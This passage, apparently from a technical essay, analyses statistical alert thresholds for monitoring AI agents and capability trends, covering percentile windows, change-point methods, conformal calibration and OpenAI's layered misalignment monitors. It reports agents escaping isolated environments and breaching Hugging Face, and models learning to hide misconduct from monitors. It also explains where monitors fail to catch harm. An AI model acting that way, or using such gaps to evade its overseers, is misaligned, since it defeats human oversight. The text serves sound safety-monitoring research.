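Suppose the developer's agents have taken about 4 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs every month for two years, and the rate then jumps to 8 and stays there. Removing a trend does not help, because the rate had no trend before the jump. The developer may have released a new kind of agent, customers may have begun to give the agents riskier work, or a new detector may be catching misconduct that the old one missed. All three produce the same series, but if only the detector changed, the agents are no more dangerous than before.

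### New models and new patterns of use

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are the most obvious example of a new kind of model. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in its index roughly coincides with their rise, but the dates do not fit very well. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI dates the break in its index to April 2024, and a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons to October. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, dates the start of the faster trend to February or March and adds that several non-reasoning models already lie on it. Even with hindsight, an analyst separating the readings before the break from those after it can choose among dates up to eight months apart.

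Use can change just as abruptly. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the collisions Cruise reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The cars had stopped driving, so the fall is not evidence that they had become safer per mile. But in the AIID, which relies on press reports, the count for autonomous vehicles rose slightly after the suspension because news coverage increased.

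### New tests, corrections and test set-ups

Changes in measurement are common in AI because models become too capable for existing tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a large revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, changed 53 of the existing ones, and moved to different software for running the tests. METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new series measures a slightly different quantity.

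An analyst who continued the old series with estimates from the new tasks would get the rate of progress wrong. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon's doubling time was 102 days on the old tasks and 188 days on the new ones. Combining the old estimate for GPT-5 (138 minutes) with the new one for Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) gives a doubling time of 90 days, shorter than on either set of tasks.

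In March 2026 METR also corrected an error in its calculations. It fits a curve to each model's results,

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old calculation penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. The correction therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a month of progress at a doubling every 89 days. Weak models' horizons had tended to come out too short. Since the error differed from model to model, no single factor converts old values into new ones.

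A test can become less reliable as models improve, even if the test itself does not change. METR has few tasks that the latest models cannot do, and its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, its estimate for the model fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can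 affect the result.

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can also greatly affect the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with another that preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

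Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Of this apparent 92-point gain, 37 points came from the change of harness and 55 from improvement on the same harness. A percentile rule would have raised an alert at either 99.9% or the 62.7% that Astra scored on the standard harness. But once the 99.9% is in the window, a later model could score 95% on the standard harness, far above Astra's score, and still be below the highest reading.

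### How a high percentile responds to a step

Suppose the developer raises an orange alert when a month's reading exceeds the 90th percentile of the previous twenty months. Under the inclusive convention, this threshold lies a tenth of the way from the eighteenth-lowest reading to the nineteenth. If the agents' misbehavior rate jumps from a steady 4 to 8, the eighteenth reading stays at 4 until three of the twenty readings are 8. The threshold then reaches 8, so the alert ends after three months, although the agents still misbehave twice as often as before.

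Now suppose a better safeguard lowers the rate from 8 to 4. The eighteenth reading remains 8 until eighteen of the twenty months are at 4. If the safeguard fails before then and the rate returns to 8, there is no alert.

| Months at the new level in the window | Threshold after a rise from 4 to 8 | Threshold after a fall from 8 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
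| 17 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 19 | 8 | 4 |

When a threshold is set at the p-th quantile of the last n readings, a lasting rise in the indicator stops triggering alerts after about (1 − p)n readings, because the higher readings then fill the share of the window above the threshold. After a lasting fall, the old high readings keep the threshold up for about pn readings. With monthly data, n = 20 and p = 0.9, alerts about a lasting danger stop after about two months, or three with interpolation, while a relapse after an improvement can go undetected for about 18 months. At the median both periods would be 10 months, so the imbalance comes from using a high percentile. The developer is least protected just after an improvement, when nobody yet knows whether the new safeguard will last.

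With noisy readings the alert fades instead of stopping. Suppose that the threshold is exactly the eighteenth reading, which is the third highest, that the readings vary independently around each level, and that the step is much larger than this variation. After a rise, the m newest readings then include the three highest in the window as soon as m is at least 3. By the rank formula for short histories, the next reading exceeds the third highest of them with probability

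3/(m + 1).

After a rise, the chance of an orange month is 75% in the fourth month, 50% in the sixth and 27% in the eleventh. After a fall, the chance that a month back at the old level triggers an alert is 3/(21 − m), where m is the number of months spent at the lower level. That chance is only 27% after ten months and 50% after fifteen.

The developer wants a quick return to green if only the detector has changed, but a quick return is a serious fault if the agents have become worse. The threshold behaves the same way in both cases, so someone has to find the cause while the alert lasts.

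### Methods that look for the break

A cumulative-sum test compares each reading with a fixed baseline, so a new level cannot become normal. It adds up the excesses over the baseline:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the new reading, μ is the baseline mean and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit h. Suppose the rate has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. A rate of 8 adds 3.5 to the sum each month and triggers the alarm in the second month. A constant rate of 5 adds 0.5 a month and triggers the alarm in the ninth, although a reading of 5 would usually be below the 90th percentile. The alarm stays on while the rate remains high. After twenty months at 8, the sum is 70 and would take eleven years at the normal rate of 4 to fall back to the limit, so in practice people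 reset the sum after dealing with the cause.

If the readings are independent and normally distributed, and the developer knows their true mean, these settings give a false alarm about once every 340 months. A mean estimated from twenty months of readings has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms occur about once every 90 months.

Change-point detection looks back over the series and divides it into segments with different means. One common algorithm, PELT, finds the division that minimises

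Σ(xₜ − mean of its segment)² + ρ × (number of breaks).

The penalty ρ prevents the algorithm from making every reading its own segment. A break between two levels reduces the sum of squares by d²ab/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of readings at each level and d is the difference between the two means. After twenty readings at the old level, a step of two standard deviations reduces it by 3.8 with one new reading, 7.3 with two and 10.4 with three. Noise aside, an algorithm with a penalty of 10 would detect the step at the third reading. With a smaller penalty, it would detect the step sooner but also treat more chance fluctuations as breaks. When Epoch AI fits two lines to capability measures, it uses the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to decide whether a break is warranted.

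A hidden-state model assumes that the process is always in one of several unobserved states. Each state produces readings around its own mean, and the process has some probability of switching states between readings. Suppose the normal state has a mean of 4 and the elevated state a mean of 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of switching is 5% a month. If the developer starts with a 5% probability of the elevated state, a reading of 6.5 raises it to 28%, and a second 6.5 the next month raises it to 76%. As long as the rate stays near 8, the probability stays near 100%, because each state's mean stays fixed. However, the method depends on the assumed states, and neither would describe a new agent with a rate of 20.

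A simpler fix is to run two percentile windows side by side and act on an alert from either. At the 90th percentile, a sixty-month window keeps the alert on for seven months after a rise instead of three. A ten-month window misses relapses for nine months after a fall instead of eighteen. But the short window has a false-alarm rate of about 17%, and the long one needs five years of data.

### Re-measuring and restarting

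If a change in measurement caused the break, the best remedy is to apply the new test to the old models. METR did this for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. METR therefore kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well.

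A developer that stores its logs can do the same with a new detector by running it on the logs from the past twenty months. All the readings in the window then come from the same detector, so the developer doesn't have to start a new window.

A percentile threshold based on past readings does not work when the agents or their use have changed, because the old readings describe a process that no longer exists. The developer can restart the baseline after the change, but then has to wait for nineteen new readings before a false-alarm rate of 5% is possible. METR's estimates include six Anthropic models released between February and November 2025. At that pace, a company that took monthly readings and restarted the baseline after every release would never collect nineteen.

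### A public-health approach to AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues tried most of these methods on real AI incidents. They took their approach from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies had to act on late and incomplete case counts, and often did so by declaring phases. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a type of AI incident: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means incidents have settled at a persistent level. The suggested measures differ by phase, ranging from simple monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting.

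The data come from the AIID, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues correct the counts before they look for breaks. First, they estimate how long reports take to arrive and scale up the counts for the latest months to correct for the delay, by up to five times for deepfakes. Then they adjust for exposure, which for autonomous vehicles is the number of miles driven autonomously in California. Deepfakes have no such figure, so they use the number of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) for eight open-source tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. For deepfakes, they also include Google searches for the term as a measure of public attention.

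The vehicle series contains 75 incidents in the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. There were none in 57% of the months, and the mean reporting delay was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a hidden-state model with six states, to match the six phases, and assumed normally distributed readings in each state. But the monthly counts take only five values, from 0 to 4. The fitted distributions shrank towards single points at these values, so the states were little more than new labels for the counts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a model designed for counts.

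They instead assigned the phases by simple rules based on each month's standardised count and its slope over three months. Besides the empty months, 20% were classed as endemic and mitigated, 13% as rapid expansion and 10% as endemic and unmitigated. No month fell in either of the rare phases, because the average is 0.6 incidents a month and a single incident is already above it. The split between mitigated and unmitigated is also sensitive to the cut-off. The stated rule uses 0.3 standard deviations, and raising this to 0.5 moves 26 months from one category to the other. The published percentages match the higher cut-off.

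California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, which provides a second record to compare with the AIID. The correlation between the two records' monthly counts was only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for a two-month reporting delay. The records put 15.3% of months in the same phase, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The study gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. PELT found three breaks in the AIID series and five in the California series, of which two coincided. It also found a break at the suspension in Cruise's own collision reports, but not in the AIID.

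This is strong evidence against using press-based counts to identify phases, but weaker evidence about danger per mile, because collision reports also rise and fall with mileage. AIID incidents per million miles declined over the four years with mileage data, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The incidents also came from several states, while the mileage data covered only California.

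### A lasting change in deepfakes

The deepfake series has 296 incidents in 103 months, from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues fitted a regression to the counts and looked for breaks in the variation left after accounting for the tools, the searches and a smooth trend. This adjusted signal rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. Incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the break and 6.5 after it. A twenty-month percentile threshold would have risen to match a clean step like this within a few months, so change-point detection retains information here that a rolling threshold loses.

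A lasting rise seems well supported, since it appears under many different settings, but its date is much less certain. The raw counts surged only in 2023. Abraham and colleagues connect the earlier break with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but they credit Roop with an explosion in 2023 in their own list of tools. A lower penalty divides the series into five segments and moves the main rise to January 2023. When they varied the half-life for the GitHub stars, the break fell in September 2021 with the original 24 months and in February 2022 with the other values.

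The labels are uncertain as well. Under the six-phase rules, the last 43 months are endemic and mitigated, but under a simplified three-phase version they are endemic and unmitigated. Abraham and colleagues prefer the second label because no outside measure has demonstrably reduced the risk at a structural level. In the five-segment version, the final eight months have 13.2 incidents a month, the highest in the series, yet the adjusted signal is close to its long-run average because the number of stars has grown so much. This could mean deepfakes have become less harmful relative to their use, or that stars are a poor measure of use.

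### Why experts make the final decision

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the models should inform a panel of experts, who then declare the phase. Experts can use information that the counts do not contain, such as when the vehicle reports show Waymo first appearing in California (February 2016), Cruise first appearing there (June 2022) and Cruise withdrawing (October 2023). Experts also know whether anyone can act on a warning. Uber stopped its tests within nine days of a fatal accident in 2018, but nobody can take back deepfake software that anonymous users have already copied.

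People can also give a public declaration more weight than its evidence supports. Four days after a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such declarations therefore call for care, whether a person or a program makes them.

The case for experts is plausible but untested. Abraham and colleagues read the vehicle reports themselves and analysed the DMV data in the same paper, so their reading cannot show that an independent panel would reach the same result. They acknowledge that the dates they identified mark changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. Their advice on downgrades is useful even without a panel. Because the latest months always lack some reports, they suggest that a live system lower the phase only after a decline has lasted a set number of months.

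In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose automating more of the diagnosis. Their system would predict how an AI system interacts with its surroundings, measure how far the observed behaviour departs from the prediction, and infer which hidden sources of risk could explain the difference. It would use fast-changing hidden variables to describe ordinary interactions and slow-changing ones to describe the risk from the AI system's data, hardware and models. A brief fluctuation should mainly affect the fast variables, while a lasting change should mainly affect the slow ones. Their system would then restrict whichever component seemed responsible, for example by switching to a different model.

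The total risk is approximately the sum of the three component risks, but Banerjee and Raju caution that it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone how much each contributes. The three components don't include changes in customers' use or in the detector. Banerjee and Raju allow for further components, such as the deployment context, but these would add more hidden quantities to infer from the same behaviour. The paper presents theorems, including results on detection delay and false alarms, and an illustrative example. The theorems depend on stated assumptions that still need to be checked in a trial on a deployed AI system.

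## Percentile thresholds on live traffic

A developer that automatically scores every conversation or agent run has plenty of readings. Suppose its agents produce a million transcripts a day, each a record of what an agent read, wrote and did. A monitor, often another AI model, gives each transcript a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. One day then provides 50,000 times as many readings as a twenty-month window of monthly readings. The developer also uses the percentile differently, to select individual transcripts for someone to read instead of to give a month a colour.

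The number of reviewers usually determines the percentile. If a developer scores a million transcripts a day and its reviewers can read 500, it sends them the 500 with the highest scores. These are 0.05% of the traffic, so the threshold is the 99.95th percentile. A million scores are enough to estimate it precisely. If the transcripts are independent and the distribution of scores doesn't change, one day's threshold will usually produce between 440 and 560 alerts the next day.

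The figure of 500 is based on staffing rather than danger. If traffic doubles and the staff stays the same, the threshold moves to the 99.975th percentile. If only 100 of the million transcripts are harmful, at least 400 of the 500 reviews will find nothing harmful.

### When harm rises and the alert count does not

Suppose the monitor scores 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts above the threshold, along with 420 harmless ones. If the number of harmful transcripts later rises to 2,000 a day and the monitor still scores 80% of them above the old threshold, about 2,020 transcripts will exceed it. But a developer that recalculates the percentile threshold every day will still send only 500 to the reviewers, so the alert count does not change.

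A frozen threshold would show the rise, but harmless changes can also push more transcripts over it. Suppose the developer releases a new model whose harmless transcripts score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because it explains its steps at greater length. If harmless scores are normally distributed, about 2,260 harmless transcripts would exceed the old threshold instead of 420. The reviewers would get more than four times as many transcripts as they can review, even though the agents behave no worse.

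The table compares the two rules. The last column assumes that harmful and harmless transcripts above the old threshold have the same distribution of scores.

| Situation | Above the frozen threshold | Harmful among these | Sent by the recalculated percentile | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 500 | 80 | 500 | 80 |
| Harmful transcripts rise to 2,000 | 2,020 | 1,600 | 500 | 396 |
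| Harmless scores shift upwards | 2,340 | 80 | 500 | 17 |

The number of harmful transcripts that reviewers confirm is not a reliable substitute for the alert count. In the second case it rises only fivefold, although harm has risen twentyfold, and it can never exceed 500. In the third case reviewers miss more of the harm because harmless transcripts crowd it out, so the confirmed number drops from 80 to 17, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

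The developer can avoid this by counting the transcripts above a frozen threshold and sending reviewers a random 500 of them. Multiplying the harmful share of the sample by the full count estimates the number of harmful transcripts above the threshold. The estimate is 396/500 × 2,020 ≈ 1,600 in the second case and 17/500 × 2,340 ≈ 80 in the third. Reviewers no longer see the most suspicious transcripts first, so a developer might divide the reviews between the highest scores and a random selection. The daily estimate is also a safety indicator, and twenty days of estimates fill a rolling window.

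Both rules miss harmful transcripts with low scores. Finding them requires a random sample of the traffic below the threshold, and there are too few human reviewers for this. If they reviewed 50 random transcripts a day, they would find a harmful one about every 200 days at the old rate and every ten days at the new one.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Sorting a whole day's scores means waiting until midnight, by which time an agent that misbehaved at nine in the morning has had fifteen hours to continue. An online rule updates the threshold after every transcript instead:

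q(t+1) = q(t) + η(1[s(t) > q(t)] − α).

Here s(t) is the score of transcript t, q(t) the threshold, α the target alert rate and η the step size. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, an alert raises a threshold of 0.9 to 0.909995. Each transcript without an alert lowers it by 0.000005, so it returns to 0.9 after 1,999 of them. The threshold therefore stays steady overall when one transcript in 2,000 triggers an alert.

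Adding up the updates for the first T transcripts shows why the alert rate approaches α. All the intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = η(A − αT),

where A is the number of alerts so far. Dividing by ηT gives

A/T − α = (q(T+1) − q(1))/(ηT).

If the threshold q stays within fixed bounds, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. When scores lie between 0 and 1, q does stay within bounds. It falls whenever it is 1 or more, because no score can exceed it, and rises whenever it is below 0, because every score exceeds it. If q starts between 0 and 1, it never moves more than 1 + η from its starting value, so the total number of alerts never differs from αT by more than (1 + η)/η, which is 101 for η = 0.01. The developer will have between 399 and 601 alerts after a day, and between 14,899 and 15,101 after thirty days.

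A smaller step makes the threshold smoother but weakens this bound. At η = 0.001 the permitted difference is 1,001 alerts, twice the daily target, so the bound is too loose to be useful on the first day.

The derivation makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it holds even if the agents or customers change, or if the monitor assigns scores at random. The result guarantees only the rate of alerts. In the example above, the rule would still send about 500 transcripts a day after harm had risen twentyfold, and only the rise in q would show the change. A developer that uses such a rule should therefore plot q as well as the alerts.

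The online rule is a close relative of adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Gibbs and Candès adjust the percentile level that sets the error margin in conformal prediction, and leave the threshold to follow from it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − e(t)),

where e(t) is 1 if the latest error fell outside the margin and γ is the step size. Applied to monitoring, e(t) is 1 for an alert. If alerts are too frequent, α(t) falls and the threshold moves to a higher percentile of past scores. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often takes that percentile from only the most recent scores, which makes the method a rolling-window percentile with a level that corrects itself. The same paper points out that much of the 2021 theory assumes a fixed set of reference scores,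 an awkward assumption when the data are shifting and recent scores are the relevant ones. The summation argument does not need it.

Choosing the step size is the main practical difficulty. One later variant, described in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), runs several copies of the rule with different step sizes and averages their levels, giving more weight to copies whose levels recently fitted the data better. It also redistributes a small part of the total weight equally, so a copy with a large step size that did badly in a calm period can regain influence after a shift.

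These refinements return the alert rate to its target sooner, which isn't always what a safety team wants. In ordinary conformal prediction, the true outcome appears after each forecast, so the correction responds to real errors. With live traffic, the developer sees every transcript's score but learns whether the transcript was harmful only if someone investigates. The correction can therefore respond only to scores, and when a real deterioration raises the alert rate, a faster correction removes that warning sooner.

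### Calibration on labelled outputs

To control errors about harm, the developer needs examples it already knows to be safe or unsafe. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) uses such examples to set a threshold for a monitor that checks a large language model's (LLM's) output as the model produces it. After each step, which may be a word fragment, a reasoning step or a whole reply, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below the threshold, λ. This scale is the reverse of the one above, because low values are the bad sign.

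Two error rates matter. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any step, and the missed-detection rate is the share of unsafe outputs that never do. To keep the first below a tolerance ε, the developer takes n safe examples and counts the number k that would trigger an alarm at a given λ. Conformal risk control, the simpler of two methods in the paper, then chooses the largest λ for which

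(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

This is the same rank formula used for short histories, so at a tolerance of 5%, up to 49 of 999 safe examples may trigger alarms. The guarantee again holds only on average. The second method replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, so the true rate stays below ε for all but a chosen small share of the possible sets of examples. As with Wilks's sample sizes, this requires a more cautious threshold or a larger sample.

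The same calculation works for missed detections, with unsafe examples in place of safe ones. With 99 unsafe examples and a tolerance of 10%, the developer chooses the smallest λ that misses no more than nine. It can then claim that the monitor catches at least 90% of unsafe outputs on average. A percentile of unlabelled traffic can't support such a claim. Schirmer and colleagues know of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a missed-detection rate. However, the developer can set a single threshold to control either the missed-detection rate or the false-alarm rate, and must then accept whatever value the other rate takes.

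They first tested the method on wrong answers to mathematical problems from the MATH dataset. Two models solved the problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right, and the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct got 26% right. The verifier was a model trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. They compared the method with two versions of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator, which trains a classifier for each step to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a wrong answer than for a right one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/ε, which is 20 for a tolerance of 5%.

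Both simple methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. The e-valuator version with the 1/ε limit exceeded its 5% and 10% tolerances on Mistral's answers, possibly because its guarantee assumes the true ratio, which the classifiers only estimate. The simple methods flagged wrong answers after about half of the steps on average. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers but much later, and an alarm near the end of an output can prevent little harm.

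The second set of tests concerned harmful content. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, the verifier was a small model trained on the dataset's training examples, and the monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where people tried over several turns to make a model misbehave, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and the monitors detected fewer than 80% of harmful outputs. The false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit on both datasets, despite the difference in detection rates.

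Results were even worse when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematical verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm tolerance of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to around half.

Schirmer and colleagues also set the threshold by missed detections in the mathematical test, and the missed detections stayed within the tolerance. False alarms were then frequent, more so for Claude than for Mistral. They connect this with Claude's larger share of correct answers, but the false-alarm rate is measured among correct answers, so it doesn't depend directly on how many there are. It seems more likely that Claude's rare mistakes look more like correct work, or that there were too few of them to set a precise threshold.

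The false-alarm tolerances in the comparison of signals, which ran from 5% to 50%, are too high for live traffic. With a million transcripts a day, a 5% tolerance would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers can read only 500. Limiting false alarms to 420 a day would require a tolerance of 0.042% and at least 2,380 safe examples. This is feasible, but the results do not show how many harmful outputs the monitor would still catch at that level. Thresholds like those in the tests are suitable for a first screen followed by a more thorough check.

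### When new traffic differs from the examples

The guarantees require the examples and the live traffic to be exchangeable. A change in only the amount of harm does not violate this, because each guarantee covers safe or unsafe outputs separately. If harmful transcripts rise from 100 to 2,000 and look the same as before, a monitor that catches 90% of them will catch 1,800 instead of 90. With 50,000 false alarms a day, however, the extra 1,710 alarms would be hard to attribute to the rise in harm, because an increase in the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 5.2% would have the same effect on the total.

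A change in the scores does violate it. Suppose again that the scores are normally distributed and a new model shifts them by half a standard deviation. If safe outputs now look more suspicious, a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 12.6%. If unsafe outputs look less suspicious, a missed-detection rate of 10% becomes 21.7%. Reviewers will notice the flood of false alarms, but the extra missed detections can go unnoticed because they reduce the number of alerts.

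Longer agent runs can cause a similar shift without any change in behaviour at each step. If each step of a safe run has an independent 0.1% chance of falling below λ, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% for a run of 50 steps and 9.5% for a run of 100. Schirmer and colleagues list as a limitation that they use the same threshold at every step, although scores may depend on the step. They did not test the method on traffic that differed from the examples.

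No set of examples includes failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access. The same score can also mean something different for a new model. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI plays down how much harder GPT-6 Astra is to monitor than earlier models. If so, a low score is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for its predecessor.

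Fresh labels are the obvious remedy. The labels needed to measure false alarms are easy to get, because almost any random transcript is a safe example. But if 100 transcripts per million are harmful, a developer would have to read about 990,000 random ones to find 99 unsafe examples. In practice, unsafe examples come from past incidents, staged attacks and synthetic transcripts, which are unlikely to be exchangeable with the harmful transcripts in live traffic. This makes a guarantee on missed detections doubtful for live traffic, where it would be most valuable.

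### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI has the best-documented system of this kind among frontier developers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers and a human response. Two press accounts, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and one from the business broadcaster NDTV Profit, explain that the early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more.

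- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms in return.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened from the agent's full history.
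- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still studying whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Traffic skips the probes and goes to layer 1 if it comes from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, or from training its most advanced models by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

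In the invented traffic, the monitor missed 20 harmful transcripts a day before the rise and 400 a day after it. A 5% sample would contain on average one of the 20, and none on 36% of days. It would contain about 20 of the 400, and multiplying that count by 20 gives an estimate of 400 with a standard error of about 87. The sample would reveal within a day the deterioration that a recalculated percentile hides, without relying on the scores. But it would contain about 50,000 transcripts, which only an automated reviewer can read, so the estimate leaves out any harmful transcripts that the reviewer fails to recognise.

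The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes as a first layer before other classifiers, because probes need orders of magnitude less compute.

Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit gives a cut-off for any of OpenAI's layers, and Diario TI notes that the company's text gives no numerical detection rates. These accounts therefore don't show whether the thresholds are fixed or move with the traffic, or how much misconduct gets past each layer. The tuning of the probes suggests that OpenAI set the first threshold to limit missed detections rather than to produce a set number of reviews. Capacity matters again at the end of the process, where false alarms keep OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock for all its traffic. Only the training of frontier models can trigger an alert to staff at any hour.

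For customers using the most capable models, a version of the system can pause a conversation but does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. A false alarm then interrupts the customer instead of taking up reviewers' time, so the right threshold may be different.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring as a form of measurement, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. A better monitor can raise the number of flags even when the agents have not changed. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two sister models, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol.

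Training can distort the count in the other direction. A model that earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it has observed this effect, so when a monitor flags a training example, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training.

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes the alert would have given staff time to interrupt the agents before they could reach external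 services.

The replay shows that the current monitors can recognise that incident, with a useful lead time of thirty hours, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next one. OpenAI expanded the system because of the incident, so its builders already knew the test case, and according to Diario TI nobody has published an independent validation. Part of the improvement comes from wider coverage rather than better thresholds, because the misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the real incident began. A replay of one attack also contains no ordinary traffic, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

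A live case from September is more persuasive because the staff did not know the answer in advance. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. This case is still a single success that the company chose to report, and calculating a detection rate would also require the number of escapes that the monitors missed.

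## Testing whether the alerts predict harm

A red month means that a reading is unusual, not necessarily that it is dangerous. The developer's agents might turn March red by opening a forbidden but harmless file thousands of times, then break into another company's systems in September after three green months. The developer has to compare past alerts with past events to find out whether alerts tend to come before harm.

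### Scoring alerts against events

The developer first writes down what counts as an event, for example an agent entering an outside system without permission. It also fixes a warning horizon, the period after an alert in which an event counts as predicted. With a three-month horizon, an event is a hit if there was an alert in the three months before it and a miss otherwise. An alert with no event in the following three months is a false alarm. The developer also needs a minimum lead time between an alert and an event. If staff take two weeks to restrict the agents, an alert two days before an event is too late to count as a hit.

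These choices have to be made before the comparison, because a search through many rules will find one that fits the past by luck. Suppose a useless rule turns 5% of months red at random. It has a 14% chance of at least one red month in the three months before any given event, and a 5.5% chance of catching at least two events out of three. Ten indicators with fifteen window lengths make 150 rules. If all of them were useless, about eight would catch at least two of the three events on average.

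The test must also use only data that the developer had at the time. Incident reports arrive late, so a test on today's complete counts can produce alerts that a live system would have raised months later or not at all. If the developer uses some events to choose the percentile, it must test the rule on other, later events.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that an event follows 2% of quarters, and that the rule raises an alert in 80% of those quarters and in 5% of all others. The share of alerts that an event follows is

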